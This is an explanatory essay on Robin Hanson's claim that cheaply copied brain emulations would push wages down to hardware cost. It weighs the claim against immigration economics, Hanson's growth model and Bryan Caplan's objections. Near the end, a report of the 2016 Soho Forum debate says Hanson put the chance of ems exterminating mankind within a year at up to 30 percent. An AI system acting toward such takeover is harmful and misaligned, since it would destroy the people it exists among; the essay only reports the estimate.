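# Robin Hanson's comparison of emulated workers with mass immigration

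## What ems are and where Hanson compares them with immigrants

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has argued since 1994 that if computers can one day run working copies of human brains, the copies will enter the labor market in enormous numbers and push wages down to about what it costs to run one. He calls such a copy an "em", short for "brain emulation", though in his early writing he used the word "upload". His fullest account is the book *The Age of Em* (2016). In the world it describes, ordinary biological humans can no longer support themselves by working, and they live on what they own.

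Hanson has also occasionally compared ems, or robots in general, with immigrants and foreigners. The similarity is obvious, since in both cases new workers enter a country's labor market, able and willing to do its jobs for pay. It is less obvious how much of his argument depends on this similarity, and judging that requires some explanation of ems and a few economic terms.

### The premise

In the conference talk *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, Hanson (2012) listed the three technologies needed to make an em: fast parallel computers, a way to scan a brain in fine spatial and chemical detail, and a model of each type of brain cell that gives its outgoing signals for any incoming ones. Someone with all three can connect the cell models in the pattern the scan recorded and run the result, which should respond as the original brain would. People could talk to it, and it might do a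 job for them if it had enough reason to.

Building an em doesn't require understanding how the brain thinks. In *When Simulations Replace Reality*, Hanson told the science journalist John Horgan that the method is like moving an old program to a new computer by writing an emulator, so the programmer doesn't have to guess how the program works and rewrite it. His wage argument depends only on the em doing the work, and he leaves aside whether it would be conscious or the same person as the original.

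Unlike human workers, ems can be copied. Hanson writes that loading an existing em into blank hardware produces two ems with the same memories and habits, whose experiences diverge from then on. A human worker takes about twenty years to raise and train, whereas the copy is already trained. Hanson had already concluded in *If Uploads Come First* (1994) that uploads could multiply as fast as factories could make brains and bodies for them, if someone would pay the factories. In *Economics Of The Singularity*, published in IEEE Spectrum in 2008, he gave a rough estimate that the first machine might cost many billions of dollars, the first copy millions, and the millionth copy thousands or less.

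In the 2012 talk Hanson argued that the supply of people limits growth. Factories can multiply machines quickly, but not people, and a person with a thousand machines gets little more done than a person with five hundred. Once factories could make workers too, that limit would disappear. He thought an economy that now doubles in about fifteen years might then double in a month, or a week.

Hanson also expects ems to enter every line of work at about the same time. On the podcast The Jim Rutt Show, he complained about a television episode in which fans can buy an em of a singer to chat with, while the rest of the world is unchanged. He objected that "ems could replace everybody on all the jobs", so if ems were cheap enough to sell to fans, they would also be used in every other job.

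In his book, Hanson assumes that ems are cheap to make, usually adds competitive markets with little regulation, and works out what would follow. He does not try to prove that ems will come. He also treats each em as a sealed box throughout the period he studies. An employer can copy it, or run it faster or slower, but cannot usefully take it apart and recombine the pieces. He guessed that other kinds of AI would be less than halfway to human-level abilities when ems arrived, which would leave a substantial era of high demand for em labor. That guess now looks doubtful, since AI has advanced quickly and nobody has yet emulated a human brain. Hanson had not given it up in 2023, when he wrote in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, published in Quillette, that ems "may long remain more cost-effective than AIs on many important tasks". Readers who think he is wrong about which will arrive first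 can still ask whether his conclusions would follow if cheap ems did come.

### Some economic terms

Labor supply is the amount of work that workers are willing to do at each wage. Immigration increases it, and so would making ems.

The marginal product of labor is the extra output from adding one more worker while everything else stays the same. It sets pay in a competitive market, because an employer loses money by paying a worker more than the worker adds, and loses the worker to a rival by paying much less. Marginal product tends to fall as the number of workers grows, because more people have to share the same machines, land and buildings.

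A small calculation shows the size of the effect. In a footnote to the 1994 article Hanson mentions a standard model in which output is roughly a product of powers of labor and capital. Take one version of it,

$$Y = K^{1/3} L^{2/3},$$

where $Y$ is output, $K$ is capital and $L$ is the number of workers. (The exponent on labor is also labor's share of income under competition, and two thirds is about the share that Hanson gives for rich countries.) The wage is then $\tfrac{2}{3}(K/L)^{1/3}$. Now let the number of workers rise a thousandfold while capital stays fixed. Output rises a hundredfold, each worker's wage falls to a tenth of what it was, and the income from each unit of capital rises a hundredfold. The numbers are an illustration and no forecast: the formula treats all workers as identical, and fixed capital means that nobody responds to those enormous returns by building more machines,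 which people certainly would. But it does show how a country can grow far richer in total while every wage in it collapses.

Two inputs are substitutes if more of one lowers the pay of the other by replacing it, and complements if more of one raises the pay of the other by making it more productive. In IEEE Spectrum, Hanson gives the mass-produced car as an example of both. It lowered the pay of saddle makers and stable hands, whose work it replaced, and raised the pay of machinists and car designers, because good design was worth more once machines could mass-produce cars. He writes that machines have so far mostly raised human incomes, because their effect as complements has outweighed their effect as substitutes.

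Hanson expects ems to reverse the balance, and he explains why by comparing tasks to a landscape. The ground is high where humans have the greatest advantage and low where machines do, and the sea covers the tasks machines do best. As machines improve, the water rises. Ordinary machines flood a strip at a time, and people move uphill to tasks that have become more valuable. But an em can do most tasks about as well as a human, so many tasks lie at nearly the same height, on a wide plateau, and a small further rise in the water covers all of it. Some peaks may stay dry. For instance, rich people might still want human servants and entertainers, and wages in those jobs could go up.

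Capital income is what people receive from owning things such as shares, land, buildings and machines, rather than from working. In the calculation above, someone who lived on wages alone would lose nine tenths of their income, but someone who had received as little as one percent of their income from capital would end up with slightly more than before.

### Where the comparison appears

Hanson first used the comparison in a 1994 article, to make a point about voters. If people lose their composure over "wage competition by foreign workers", he wrote, imagine how they would react to competition from "machine-people" with strange values. He also argues at length that wages would fall, but his example there is a contract lawyer who agrees to copy herself. He mentions foreign workers only when he turns to politics. Still, he treats the two cases as wage competition of differing strength.

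The programmer Hal Finney made the next comparison in July 2000, on a mailing list called Extropians. He doubted that the public would put up with uploads, because people dislike losing their jobs and "That's where much of the opposition to immigration comes from." He thought uploads would seem far more threatening than immigrants, so people would vote to restrict them. Hanson (2000), in *Re: Corporate Uploads Take Over*, did not dispute the likeness. He granted that many scenarios were plausible, but asked how diversified people's holdings are, since most people would gain if most owned a good spread of assets besides their own earning power. He also asked how hard other nations would try to stop it if one nation let uploads in and most of its citizens grew rich. Hanson thus shifted the discussion from what people earn to what they own, as he did in most of his later answers to the worry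 about wages.

Hanson's 2008 article in IEEE Spectrum makes the comparison only through the word "undocumented." He argued that modest enforcement could not keep cheap robots out, so large numbers of them would exist and only their legal status would be uncertain. They might be "undocumented" illegals, slaves of their owners, free minds who rent their bodies and face eviction if they fall behind, or free minds in debt who face repossession. He added that his economic conclusions depend little on which of these is most common.

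Hanson's longest comparison, the October 2009 Overcoming Bias post *Prefer Law to Values*, covers all robots, not only ems. He had asked his law and economics students what sort of future robots they would like. Most wanted weak, short-lived robots of low status, and said that Hanson should lose all human privileges if he chose to become a robot. He concluded that "anti-robot feelings are even stronger than anti-immigrant feelings". He then asked which immigrants a sensible citizen would want. Short, stupid and sickly immigrants would be easy to look down on, but capable, law-abiding ones would be better trading partners, even if their values were odd. He allowed some exceptions, since newcomers might crowd one's favorite hiking trails, vote to overturn the laws that help one prosper, or be unhappy enough to revolt.

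In the same post, Hanson uses a different comparison for the later period, when robots are vastly more capable than people. Humans are then like migrants choosing a foreign country to retire in. They have savings but few skills to offer, and they care mainly that the locals respect property.

Hanson returned to the theme in the spring of 2010 in the Overcoming Bias post *Seek Peace, Not Values*, a reply to a paper on artificial minds by the philosopher David Chalmers. He sorted the reasons for fearing robots into three that people already have for fearing foreigners: an inherited fear of strangers, the prospect that richer outsiders will outbid one's descendants for scarce things such as sea views, and war and theft. He found no other reasons in Chalmers's paper and advised treating robots "like generic foreigners", with caution and an expectation of gains from trade. He again used the car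 as his example when discussing wages. People with a strong inherited taste for working with horses could expect their relative pay to fall, and the horses did far worse, since most could not earn their keep. The foreigners in this post are largely people in other countries, such as China and India. Immigrants and ems can also take local jobs, so the gains from trade with distant nations do not show what would happen to local wages.

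The comparison is missing from some places where a reader might expect it. Hanson's 2023 article for Quillette does not mention immigrants and only complains in general terms about "othering", his word for marking out a group for suspicion or exclusion. The chapter summaries on the website of *The Age of Em* do not mention immigrants either, though several of those chapters cover wages and work.

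None of these texts contains a worked model of ems as immigrants, with figures for arrivals and the effect on pay. Hanson reasons about labor supply, and he makes scattered comparisons between ems and foreigners, mostly about politics, law and fear. The full analogy, in which cheap ems are an extreme case of mass immigration, is a reconstruction that combines the two. It is a fair reconstruction, because he discussed wage competition from both ems and immigrants as early as 1994. But he has not defended the analogy in detail, and a flaw in it is not necessarily a flaw in his argument.

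### The argument in three steps

The reasoning itself Hanson has stated many times, most plainly in the 2012 talk. It runs as follows.

1. Many new workers arrive. Once one em can do a job well, its copies can do it too, and their number depends on how fast factories can build hardware and on who will pay for it. Human birth rates and schooling no longer hold the workforce back.

2. Wages fall. The new workers are close substitutes for humans in nearly every job, so no employer has a reason to pay a human more than an equivalent em costs. In the book Hanson puts almost all wages within roughly a factor of four of the cost of renting an em's hardware and supporting utilities. For an em that is close to a subsistence wage, meaning pay that just covers the cost of keeping a worker going. A human, who needs food and a house, could not live on it.

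3. Humans live on capital income. Land, buildings and shares in businesses become far more valuable as the economy grows, so that even a small holding could support its owner in comfort. Hanson's usual comparison is with today's retirees, who no longer earn wages and whose property the rest of society leaves alone. The step does nothing for a person who reaches the em era owning only the ability to work.

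## What immigration economics says about a very large influx of workers

Hanson's second step is that wages fall when enough new workers arrive. Economists have studied for decades how immigration affects the pay of people already in the country, whom they call natives. In theory, an influx increases the supply of labor and at first lowers wages. Most measured effects are small, however, and some natives' wages seem to have risen. Whether this counts against Hanson depends on how closely those immigrants resembled ems and how many there were.

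### Fixed capital and growing capital

The textbook model has one product and one kind of worker. The Harvard economist George Borjas (2013), in *The analytics of the wage effect of immigration*, works through its two extreme cases. In the short run the stock of capital is fixed, so an influx lowers the wage and raises the return to capital, as in the thousandfold calculation above. In the long run the high return attracts investment until the return falls back to its old level. The model assumes constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling every input doubles output, so pay depends only on the ratio of capital to labor. If the workforce grows by 10 percent, capital eventually grows by 10 percent too, and the wage returns to its old level.

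Borjas also quantifies the short-run effect. If labor receives 70 percent of income, roughly its share in the United States, each 1 percent increase in workers lowers the wage by about 0.3 percent while capital stays fixed. Once capital has fully adjusted, the effect on the wage is zero. While capital is still adjusting, the effect should lie between these two figures.

The National Academies' *The Economic and Fiscal Consequences of Immigration* (2017) explains that while capital is fixed, natives as a group gain slightly from immigration, because the newcomers add more to output than they earn in wages. This difference, called the immigration surplus, goes to the owners of capital. In the report's example, the workforce of a $17.5 trillion economy grows by 1 percent. The surplus is only $199 million, while about $39.6 billion, nearly 200 times as much, moves from natives' wages to owners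 of capital. But the surplus grows with the square of the influx, so an influx of 10 percent yields $19.9 billion.

A much larger influx changes the proportions. As an illustration, take the earlier formula for output with labor's share set at 70 percent,

$$Y = K^{0.3} L^{0.7},$$

and suppose that humans at first do all the work and own all the capital. Then 99 ems arrive for every human worker. They are just as productive as humans and bring no capital with them. The workforce has grown a hundredfold, and output rises by a factor of $100^{0.7}$, or about 25. The middle column of the table shows the result. In the last column capital has grown a hundredfold as well.

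| Level compared with before | Same capital | Capital also up 100-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 25 | 100 |
| Wage | 0.25 | 1 |
| Return on each unit of capital | 25 | 1 |
| Income of a human who owns nothing | 0.25 | 1 |
| Total human income | 7.7 | 1, if humans own none of the new capital |

With capital fixed, humans' total income is 7.7 times as high, yet a human who owns no capital loses three quarters of their income. How many humans lose that much depends on how widely they hold capital. The surplus is about thirteen times the wages that humans lose, whereas with the 1 percent influx it was a tiny fraction of them. The gains from a very large influx could therefore easily compensate the losers, but someone would have to arrange the transfers.

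When capital catches up, the wage recovers and the windfall disappears, because both the lower wage and the windfall came from the shortage of capital. The National Academies panel illustrates this with hypothetical immigrants who each bring as much capital as a native has, so wages don't change and natives gain nothing. Humans who saved and built the new capital would own it and collect the income.

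Hanson's argument depends heavily on whether capital can grow as fast as the workforce. With ordinary immigration it usually can, given time, but more capital may not keep wages up if factories can make workers as easily as machines.

### The Mariel boatlift

On April 20, 1980, Fidel Castro declared that Cubans could emigrate to the United States from the port of Mariel. About 125,000 reached Florida by boat within months, and about half of them settled in Miami. Immigrants usually choose cities where jobs are plentiful, which makes their effect on wages hard to isolate. In this case, Castro's decision determined when they came, regardless of Miami's demand for workers.

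David Card (1989), in *The Impact of the Mariel Boatlift on the Miami Labor Market*, compared wages and unemployment in Miami from 1979 to 1985 with those in Atlanta, Houston, Los Angeles and Tampa-St. Petersburg. The boatlift increased Miami's labor force by 7 percent. Card found virtually no effect on the wages or unemployment of less-skilled workers who were not Cuban. Black workers' wages held steady in Miami through 1981 while they fell in the comparison cities. Their wages in Miami dipped in 1982 and 1983, which Card attributed to the recession. The average Cuban wage fell, but adding the low-paid newcomers to the average was enough to explain the drop.

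Borjas challenged this result in *The Wage Impact of the Marielitos* (2017). About 60 percent of the new arrivals had not finished high school, so the boatlift increased the number of dropouts in Miami's workforce by 18.4 percent, compared with 8.4 percent for the workforce as a whole. Borjas looked only at non-Hispanic male dropouts aged 25 to 59 and found that their wages had fallen by 10 to 30 percent. Their wages therefore fell by 0.5 to 1.5 percent for each 1 percent of extra workers, considerably more than the textbook figure.

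However, before 1990 the survey he used reached only about twenty such men in Miami each year on average. Clemens and Hunt (2019), in *The Labor Market Effects of Refugee Waves*, showed that the racial makeup of these subsamples changed sharply at about the time of the boatlift, for reasons unrelated to it. Black workers in Miami earned less on average than white workers, so the measured wage could fall even if nobody's pay did. Clemens and Hunt concluded that refugee waves have had little effect on the average native, and that the evidence does not support claims of large harm to dropouts.

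A later episode shows how noisy a comparison of a few cities can be. In his MIT lecture notes, Angrist (2024), in *Do Immigrants Take American Jobs?*, recalls that in 1994 the US Navy diverted a second Cuban flotilla to Guantánamo Bay. Between 1993 and 1995 black unemployment in Miami nevertheless rose by 6.3 percentage points relative to Card's four comparison cities. A researcher who didn't know about the diversion might have blamed the immigrants. (Borjas replies that many of these Cubans did reach the United States in the end.)

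Card's result looks more reliable than Borjas's, because Card's larger samples are less affected by chance and Clemens and Hunt can explain the discrepancy. Even so, the boatlift was an influx of only 7 or 8 percent, and Miami's employers may have adapted to it. *How Did the Miami Labor Market Absorb the Mariel Immigrants?* (2004), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, reports that workers in Miami afterwards used computers less than workers in similar cities, which suggests that firms chose methods suited to unskilled labor. That kind of adjustment helps when the mix of skills changes, but it would help less if every kind of worker became abundant at once.

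### National estimates

Workers and firms can move between cities, so the effect of an influx may spread beyond the place where the immigrants settle. Borjas and others therefore studied the whole country instead. In their "factor-supply" approach, they sort the national workforce by education and experience, treat immigration as an addition to each group, and calculate how much each group's wage should change.

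Working Immigrants' *Borjas on immigration's impact on U.S. labor markets* (2016) summarizes one such calculation for 1990 to 2010. Immigration raised the hours worked by high school dropouts by 25.9 percent, and lowered their wages by 6.2 percent in the short run and 3.1 percent in the long run. The economist Bryan Caplan, an advocate of open immigration, reprinted a similar table from Borjas's textbook in Bet On It's *Borjas, Wages, and Immigration*. In that table, immigration lowered the wages of all native workers by 3.4 percent in the short run and had exactly zero effect in the long run. Caplan welcomed the zero, but it follows from the textbook model's assumption that capital has caught up. Nobody measured it separately, so it can't show that capital would also catch up with ems.

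Economists disagree even about the sign of the raw correlation between immigration and natives' wages. In their review of Borjas's *Immigration Economics*, Card and Peri (2016) trace much of the dispute to how immigration is measured. Borjas uses the share of immigrants in each skill group. That share also falls when natives join the group, which they tend to do when its wages are rising, so using it can make immigration look harmful. Card and Peri instead divide the number of new immigrants by the group's earlier size, and the strong negative correlation disappears.

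*Immigration's Effect on US Wages and Employment Redux* (Caiumi and Peri 2025), the most recent work in this line, is more favorable still. Caiumi and Peri divided American workers into 32 groups by education and experience. To separate the effect of immigration from that of changing demand, they predicted each group's inflow from older patterns of migration by country of origin. They calculate that immigration between 2000 and 2023 raised the wages of natives with a high school education or less by 2.6 to 3.4 percent and had an effect close to zero on the wages of college graduates. The average gain for natives was 0.6 to 0.7 percent, too small to distinguish from zero.

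The makeup of the influx explains most of this. Immigration added about 17 percent to the work done by college graduates over those 23 years, and it slightly reduced the work done by dropouts. Less-educated natives gained because the newcomers were mostly unlike them. Caiumi and Peri also found that immigrants and natives with the same education and experience are not perfect substitutes. Natives moved toward jobs that depend on communication, where their language skills give them an advantage, and left more of the manual work to immigrants.

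### Robots counted as immigrants

Borjas and Freeman (2019), in *From Immigrants to Robots*, modeled both immigrants and industrial robots as additions to labor supply and asked how many workers one robot was equivalent to. Their data covered American industries from 2004 to 2016. Firms may buy robots because wages are high, so Borjas and Freeman used robot shipments to the same industries in Japan and Germany to isolate the effect of better technology.

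Adding one robot to an industry lowered wages and employment there by about as much as adding two or three workers, or three or four for some groups of workers. Adding one immigrant had a much smaller effect. College graduates' wages, however, rose with the number of robots. By 2016 there were about 16 robots for every 100 workers in computer manufacturing and 12 in the car industry, but almost none in most other industries, so there were too few robots to affect national wages much.

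These figures cover factory machines that weld, assemble and move parts, and they exclude software. They still give Hanson some support, since a machine that does a worker's job seems to affect pay much as an extra worker would. The graduates' gain also fits his account, because these robots, unlike ems, could not do graduates' jobs.

### Complements, customers and capital

A critic could use this evidence against Hanson by arguing that ems should affect wages in the same way immigrants do. Immigrants complement natives, spend their wages and attract investment, so pay does not collapse as feared.

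Caiumi and Peri attribute the complementarity between immigrants and natives to differences in language, culture and schooling, but an em copied from a native shares all three with that native. Ems could also match the whole range of human skills, so they would not be mostly unlike any large group of humans. Even among real workers, the complementarity is weak. In Caiumi and Peri's main estimate, natives' pay relative to immigrants' rises by about 0.065 percent for each 1 percent rise in the ratio of immigrants to natives. If, purely for illustration, the same figure held for ems, and humans and ems earned the same when their numbers were equal, humans would earn about 35 percent more than ems once ems outnumbered them a hundred to one. That would help humans little if em pay had fallen to the cost of hardware.

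Increased demand for a country's products can offset part of the fall in wages caused by extra workers. In one of Borjas's examples, it halves the short-run fall, from 0.3 to 0.15 percent for each 1 percent of extra workers. He adds that the wage loss becomes permanent if the number of customers grows more slowly than the number of workers, for instance because immigrants send much of their pay abroad. Ems would spend most of their pay on hardware, energy and cooling, and other ems could do the work this spending would create.

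The argument about capital is stronger, and one version of it applies directly to ems. An immigrant cook lowers other cooks' pay by offering diners better value, so everyone who isn't a cook can buy more with their wages. If newcomers entered every occupation at once, each native would lose as a seller and gain as a buyer, and the two effects might cancel out. On this view, a box of a trillion minds is like another Japan to trade with, and people generally gain from trade with Japan.

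In the hundredfold example, the losses and gains cancel exactly if capital also grows a hundredfold. If capital is fixed, output per worker falls to a quarter, so prices cannot fall as far as wages, and the difference goes to owners. Japan comes with its own land and factories, whereas the ems in the example bring only their labor. Land is a particular difficulty because nobody can make much more of it. Borjas remarked in 2013 that economists had shown little interest in how immigration works when some input is fixed and returns diminish, which is the case that matters most here.

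A hundredfold workforce is also far outside anything economists have observed. It would be an increase of 9,900 percent, whereas Caiumi and Peri's largest figure for a single skill group, the most experienced college graduates, is about 39 percent over 23 years. This difference weakens the evidence against Hanson but doesn't support him, so his case has to rest on theory.

Even Caplan, who wants open borders, has accepted that scale matters. Writing on Econlib in November 2008, he argued that immigration restrictions give low-skilled workers in rich countries a bigger government privilege than any that corporations receive. He repeated his view that actual immigration hurts these workers less than most people think. But billions of low-skilled people would like to move, he wrote, and that is "more than enough to sharply reduce the wages of lower-skilled workers" born in rich countries. He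 offered no model, and one reader objected that the migrants would be consumers too. His concession covers only low-skilled workers, since skilled natives could expect to gain from billions of new people to work with. Because an employer could copy a surgeon as easily as a cleaner, skilled workers could not expect the same gain from ems.

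## Why copying would hold wages near the cost of hardware

After ordinary immigration, investment in machines and buildings can eventually bring wages back up. With ems, investors could instead use that money to make more ems, and would do so whenever an em earned more than it cost. Hanson's argument for low wages depends on this choice. He first presented the argument in a story about a contract lawyer and later put it into equations.

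### The contract lawyer

In the 1994 article, Hanson imagines an em who works as a contract lawyer and is indifferent to having more copies of herself. Someone offers to pay for a copy. The original would keep her job, spouse and possessions, while the copy would start with nothing. She agrees if she expects the copy to find life worth living, which depends on whether the wage covers some minimum standard of living. If the wage is well above that, the copy could instead borrow the price of its brain and body and repay the loan from its earnings.

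The same reasoning applies to each further copy. Suppose, with invented figures, that contract lawyers earn $100,000 a year, that an em's loan payments and running costs come to $10,000, and that one em lawyer would accept $5,000 on top of that for herself. She will agree to further copies as long as the wage is above $15,000. Another em lawyer who wants $50,000 for herself will stop copying when the wage falls to $60,000, but the first lawyer's copies will keep pushing it down. Hanson concludes that even a few ems like the first would bring the wage of the whole trade down to about the lowest that any of them will accept. Many of the earlier lawyers lose their jobs, although the total number of contract lawyers rises, and a large fraction of them are copies of one person.

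An immigrant willing to work for $15,000 fills one job and hardly affects anyone else's pay, but an em willing to work for that wage could be copied to fill every job in the trade.

Hanson uses "a few" to mean enough ems that they can't conspire to keep wages high. He recognizes that a family of copies might decide jointly how many copies to make, much as a software company sets its prices, so the argument needs rival families in each trade. Wages would also take time to fall, because people learn most jobs by working alongside others, and early ems without good bodies would threaten programmers sooner than janitors. If no em had been trained in some trade, lenders would have to finance the training first, which would slow the fall in wages but not prevent it.

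Hanson argues that selection would push wages toward bare subsistence, even though few people today would work for so little. As wages drop, the ems who still agree to be copied are those who value life even when it is hard, and they soon make up most of the population. Lenders would look for such people from the start, because they are the most likely to repay. He expects ems to give up whatever doesn't help them produce more in the long run, but not to become as poor as possible.

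### The full cost of an em

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson extends this to every trade and concludes that wages would be close to the cost of an em's hardware. In a passage that Caplan reprinted on Econlib, he calls this outcome Malthusian, after Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that wages fall to near subsistence when population can grow faster than output. Hanson assumes there that enough ems are willing to copy themselves and that they have not organized to avoid competing. He expects enough competition for this outcome by the time about 1,000 humans have been scanned.

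Hanson itemized the cost in an interview for io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?* The wage for each type of job would fall to the cost of renting and running the hardware, plus the cost of training one em divided by the number of trained copies, plus whatever extra is needed to get two productive ems to compete for the job. Training that costs a million dollars adds only $100 to the cost of each em if 10,000 copies share it. Skill would therefore bring little extra pay. He expects an em economy to employ more lawyers and fewer janitors, since firms today hire fewer lawyers than they would if lawyers were less expensive.

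A minimum wage could keep pay higher, but Hanson told io9 that it would put a jurisdiction at a disadvantage against its rivals. He also said that employers would run hidden copies to evade the minimum, so it might need draconian enforcement.

### The growth model

In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, Hanson built machine workers into a standard model of economic growth. Output is

$$Y = A L^{\alpha} K^{\beta} M^{\gamma}, \qquad L = H + U.$$

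Here $A$ is the general level of technology, $M$ is ordinary computers, and $K$ is all other capital, including education. Labor $L$ is the sum of human labor $H$ and the labor $U$ of machines, including ems, that are intelligent enough to replace humans. Ordinary computers complement workers, while machine workers substitute for humans one for one.

People either consume output or invest it, and investors can buy $K$, $M$ or $U$. They move their money to whatever pays best until all three earn the same return, the interest rate $I$. A computer costs $P$, and $P$ keeps falling, so its owner has to earn interest on the price and also make up for the value it loses. The yearly rental cost is therefore

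$$(I - \ln' P)\,P,$$

where $\ln' P$ is the rate at which the price changes, a negative number. For example, if a computer costs $1,000, the interest rate is 5 percent and prices fall at a rate of 35 percent a year, it has to earn about $400 a year.

While computers are expensive, renting a machine worker costs more than paying a person's wage, so nobody builds machine workers. During this period, wages rise with output per person, as they have in the past. Once computers are cheap enough, investors build machine workers until the wage equals the rental cost.

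The amount of other capital, $K$, does not appear in that cost. More factories would raise the marginal product of labor, but investors would then find it profitable to add machine workers until the wage fell back to the rental cost. The main difference from immigration is that investors who see high returns after an influx of immigrants can build equipment for them but can't manufacture more workers.

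The model also gives a growth rate for output,

$$\ln' Y = \frac{\ln' A + \tilde{\alpha} \ln' H - \tilde{\gamma} \ln' P}{1 - \beta - \tilde{\gamma}}.$$

Without machine workers, $\tilde{\alpha} = \alpha$ and $\tilde{\gamma} = \gamma$. With them, $\tilde{\alpha} = 0$ and $\tilde{\gamma} = \alpha + \gamma$, because computers have taken over labor's part in production. Hanson chose values he considered conservative. He set $\alpha = .25$, $\beta = .5$ and $\gamma = .02$, and assumed that the human population grows by 1.5 percent a year, general technology improves by 1 percent a year, and computer prices halve every two years. The last column of the table shows a variation in which some jobs are still done only by humans.

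| | No machine workers | Machine workers in all jobs | Some human-only jobs ($\tilde{\alpha} = .05$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of output per year | 4.3% | 45% | 31% |
| Output doubles in | 16 years | 18 months | 27 months |
| Human wages | rise 2.8% a year | halve every two years | eventually rise about 30% a year |

After ten years at the rates in the middle column, output would be about 90 times as large, the workforce nearly 2,900 times as large, and each worker's wage 1/32 of its old level.

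The last column shows an exception that Hanson himself raises. Buyers may want some services only from humans, perhaps because being served by a human confers status. If buyers spend a fixed share of a growing income on these services, human wages grow with output. Wages would still fall at first, as people who had lost other jobs crowded into this work. The exception also requires rich customers who care about being served by a human, and ems earning subsistence wages are unlikely to be such customers.

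Some of the model's simplifications make the change look faster than it would be. The model assumes that machines are ready for use as soon as someone pays for them and that they never wear out. The wage result requires that interest rates don't rise very quickly, because the cost of renting a machine includes interest.

### Comparative advantage

Humans will always have a comparative advantage in producing something, as economists often point out in reply to fears about automation. This means that humans give up less of other goods than machines do to produce it. It doesn't guarantee that wages will stay above any particular level.

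Suppose that in an hour an em can draft six contracts or cook three meals, and a human can draft one contract or cook one meal. The em gives up two contracts for every meal it cooks, and the human gives up only one, so the human should cook. Now suppose that an hour of em labor costs 30 cents. An em can then cook a meal for 10 cents, so nobody will pay a human more than that, and the human earns at most 10 cents an hour. Drafting contracts would pay only 5 cents an hour, so specializing in cooking doubles the human's pay but leaves it far too low to live on. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, an essay for the research institute Epoch AI, likewise argues that comparative advantage shows that both sides gain from trade but doesn't guarantee wages high enough to buy food.

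In a second version of his model, Hanson ranks jobs by how much better humans are at them than computers. Computers first take over the jobs where the human advantage is smallest. The human wage equals the rental cost of a computer multiplied by the human advantage in the job where humans and computers cost the same. If that advantage has an upper limit, wages eventually fall almost as fast as computer prices, but if it keeps growing quickly enough as computers move into harder jobs, wages can keep rising. An em can do about what its original could, so it is hard to imagine humans having a large and growing advantage outside human-only services.

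Computers might also take over jobs quickly. In one of Hanson's examples, the human advantage is three times as large in the job three quarters of the way up the ranking as in the job one quarter of the way up. If computer prices halve every two years and output per person grows by 22 percent a year, the share of jobs done by computers rises from a quarter to three quarters in four years.

### Why anyone would make so many ems

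When Caplan criticized the book on Econlib in June 2016, a reader, Bill Woolsey, asked what all these ems would produce and for whom, since retired humans could use only so much and working ems would have little time for entertainment. Hanson replied that a subsistence economy mostly produces what its members need to subsist, which for ems means computers, energy, cooling, structures and communication. Woolsey objected in a later Econlib comment that sexual desire drives population growth in Malthus's theory, and ems have no equivalent. It seemed irrational to him to build hardware just to run more free software.

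The contract lawyer example gives most of the answer, because nobody in it wants a large population. Each copy exists because a lender expects a profit and the em expects a life worth living. Woolsey is right that somebody has to value the lender's profit. If the owners of capital preferred to consume their income, the em population would grow more slowly and interest rates would be higher. That would raise the wage somewhat, but in the earlier example, increasing the interest rate from 5 to 15 percent raises the rental cost of a $1,000 computer only from about $400 to $500.

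Caplan's main economic objection was to the speed of growth. Hanson's book assumes, for concreteness, that the em economy doubles every month, which is far faster than anything in the table. Hanson argued that a 3D printer can already make about half of its own parts in three days, so if the other half took ten times as long, it could reproduce itself in five weeks. He also argued that if the next era outpaces industry by about as much as industry outpaced farming, the economy should double in a week to a month. Caplan answered that hundreds of bottlenecks would slow growth, such as zoning, natural resources and any crucial task that ems did badly. He said he would be amazed if ems even doubled the world's growth rate.

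In *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson replied that the same argument could have ruled out the jumps from foraging to farming and from farming to industry. He said that obstacles probably delayed those changes but people overcame them, and that a city or nation that removed the obstacles to em growth might quickly dominate the world. Caplan answered on Econlib that monthly doubling means overcoming "an accelerating series of bottlenecks", and he put its chance at one in a million, even if ems arrive.

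Caplan has the stronger argument about monthly doubling, though his estimate of one in a million looks overconfident. Two past jumps are weak evidence for a third. In the growth paper, Hanson cited a similar projection from historical data, which gave a median date of around 2025 for an economy that doubles every one or two years, but nothing like that has happened. His equations are also very sensitive to small changes in their parameters. In a variant where technology improves with experience, lowering the exponent on human labor from .25 to .241 cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and at .24 the model no longer has a steady growth rate.

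The wage argument would hold even with growth much slower than monthly doubling. Bottlenecks in making em hardware would keep ems scarce and wages up, but bottlenecks in land, roads or factories would push wages down, because a growing number of ems would have to share them. Caplan seems to accept most of the wage argument. On the book's release day, he wrote on Econlib that the Malthusian model, a "colossal failure" for biological humans over recent centuries, finally works once people can copy minds. In *Hanson's Predictions*, where he commented on randomly chosen pages of the book, he responded "Agree" to a passage saying that few humans could earn wages in competition with ems, except by serving other humans directly.

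Caplan nevertheless took the negative side when he debated Hanson in New York on October 17, 2016, at the Soho Forum (2016), a debate series. The resolution was "Robots will eventually dominate the world and eliminate human abilities to earn wages." According to Skenazy (2016), in *What Will Happen When the Robots Take Over?*, Caplan argued that few people would volunteer for a scan that slices up their brain, and that employers would copy only docile workers. Hanson thought that firms would want the most brilliant workers, including cutthroat ones, and that people would volunteer once many others had. Caplan complained on Econlib (2016) that Hanson used "dominate" so weakly that tractors already dominate farming. He also reported that Hanson gave ems a 30 percent chance of exterminating mankind within a year. Hanson corrected this in the comments to at most 30 percent. The audience vote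 was a tie.

Caplan's points about volunteers and docility don't show that wages would stay high. A few volunteers are enough to lower wages because they can be copied, as in the contract lawyer example, and docile ems would presumably accept less pay than ambitious ones.

### The same dispute about AI

Economists have recently debated whether artificial intelligence that can do all human work could drive down human wages in a similar way. Several of their arguments also apply to ems.

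Barnett treats such AI as an enormous increase in labor supply. In the short run, he argues, AI workers may multiply faster than the physical capital they need. The world's computing power doubles every few years, while doubling the American railroad network would be a huge undertaking. Faster innovation could offset this for many years. But innovation has physical limits, and once it slows, fixed resources such as land and energy would push wages down even if other capital kept pace. He guesses that human wages have a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. He is more optimistic about people's welfare, because they could have other income.

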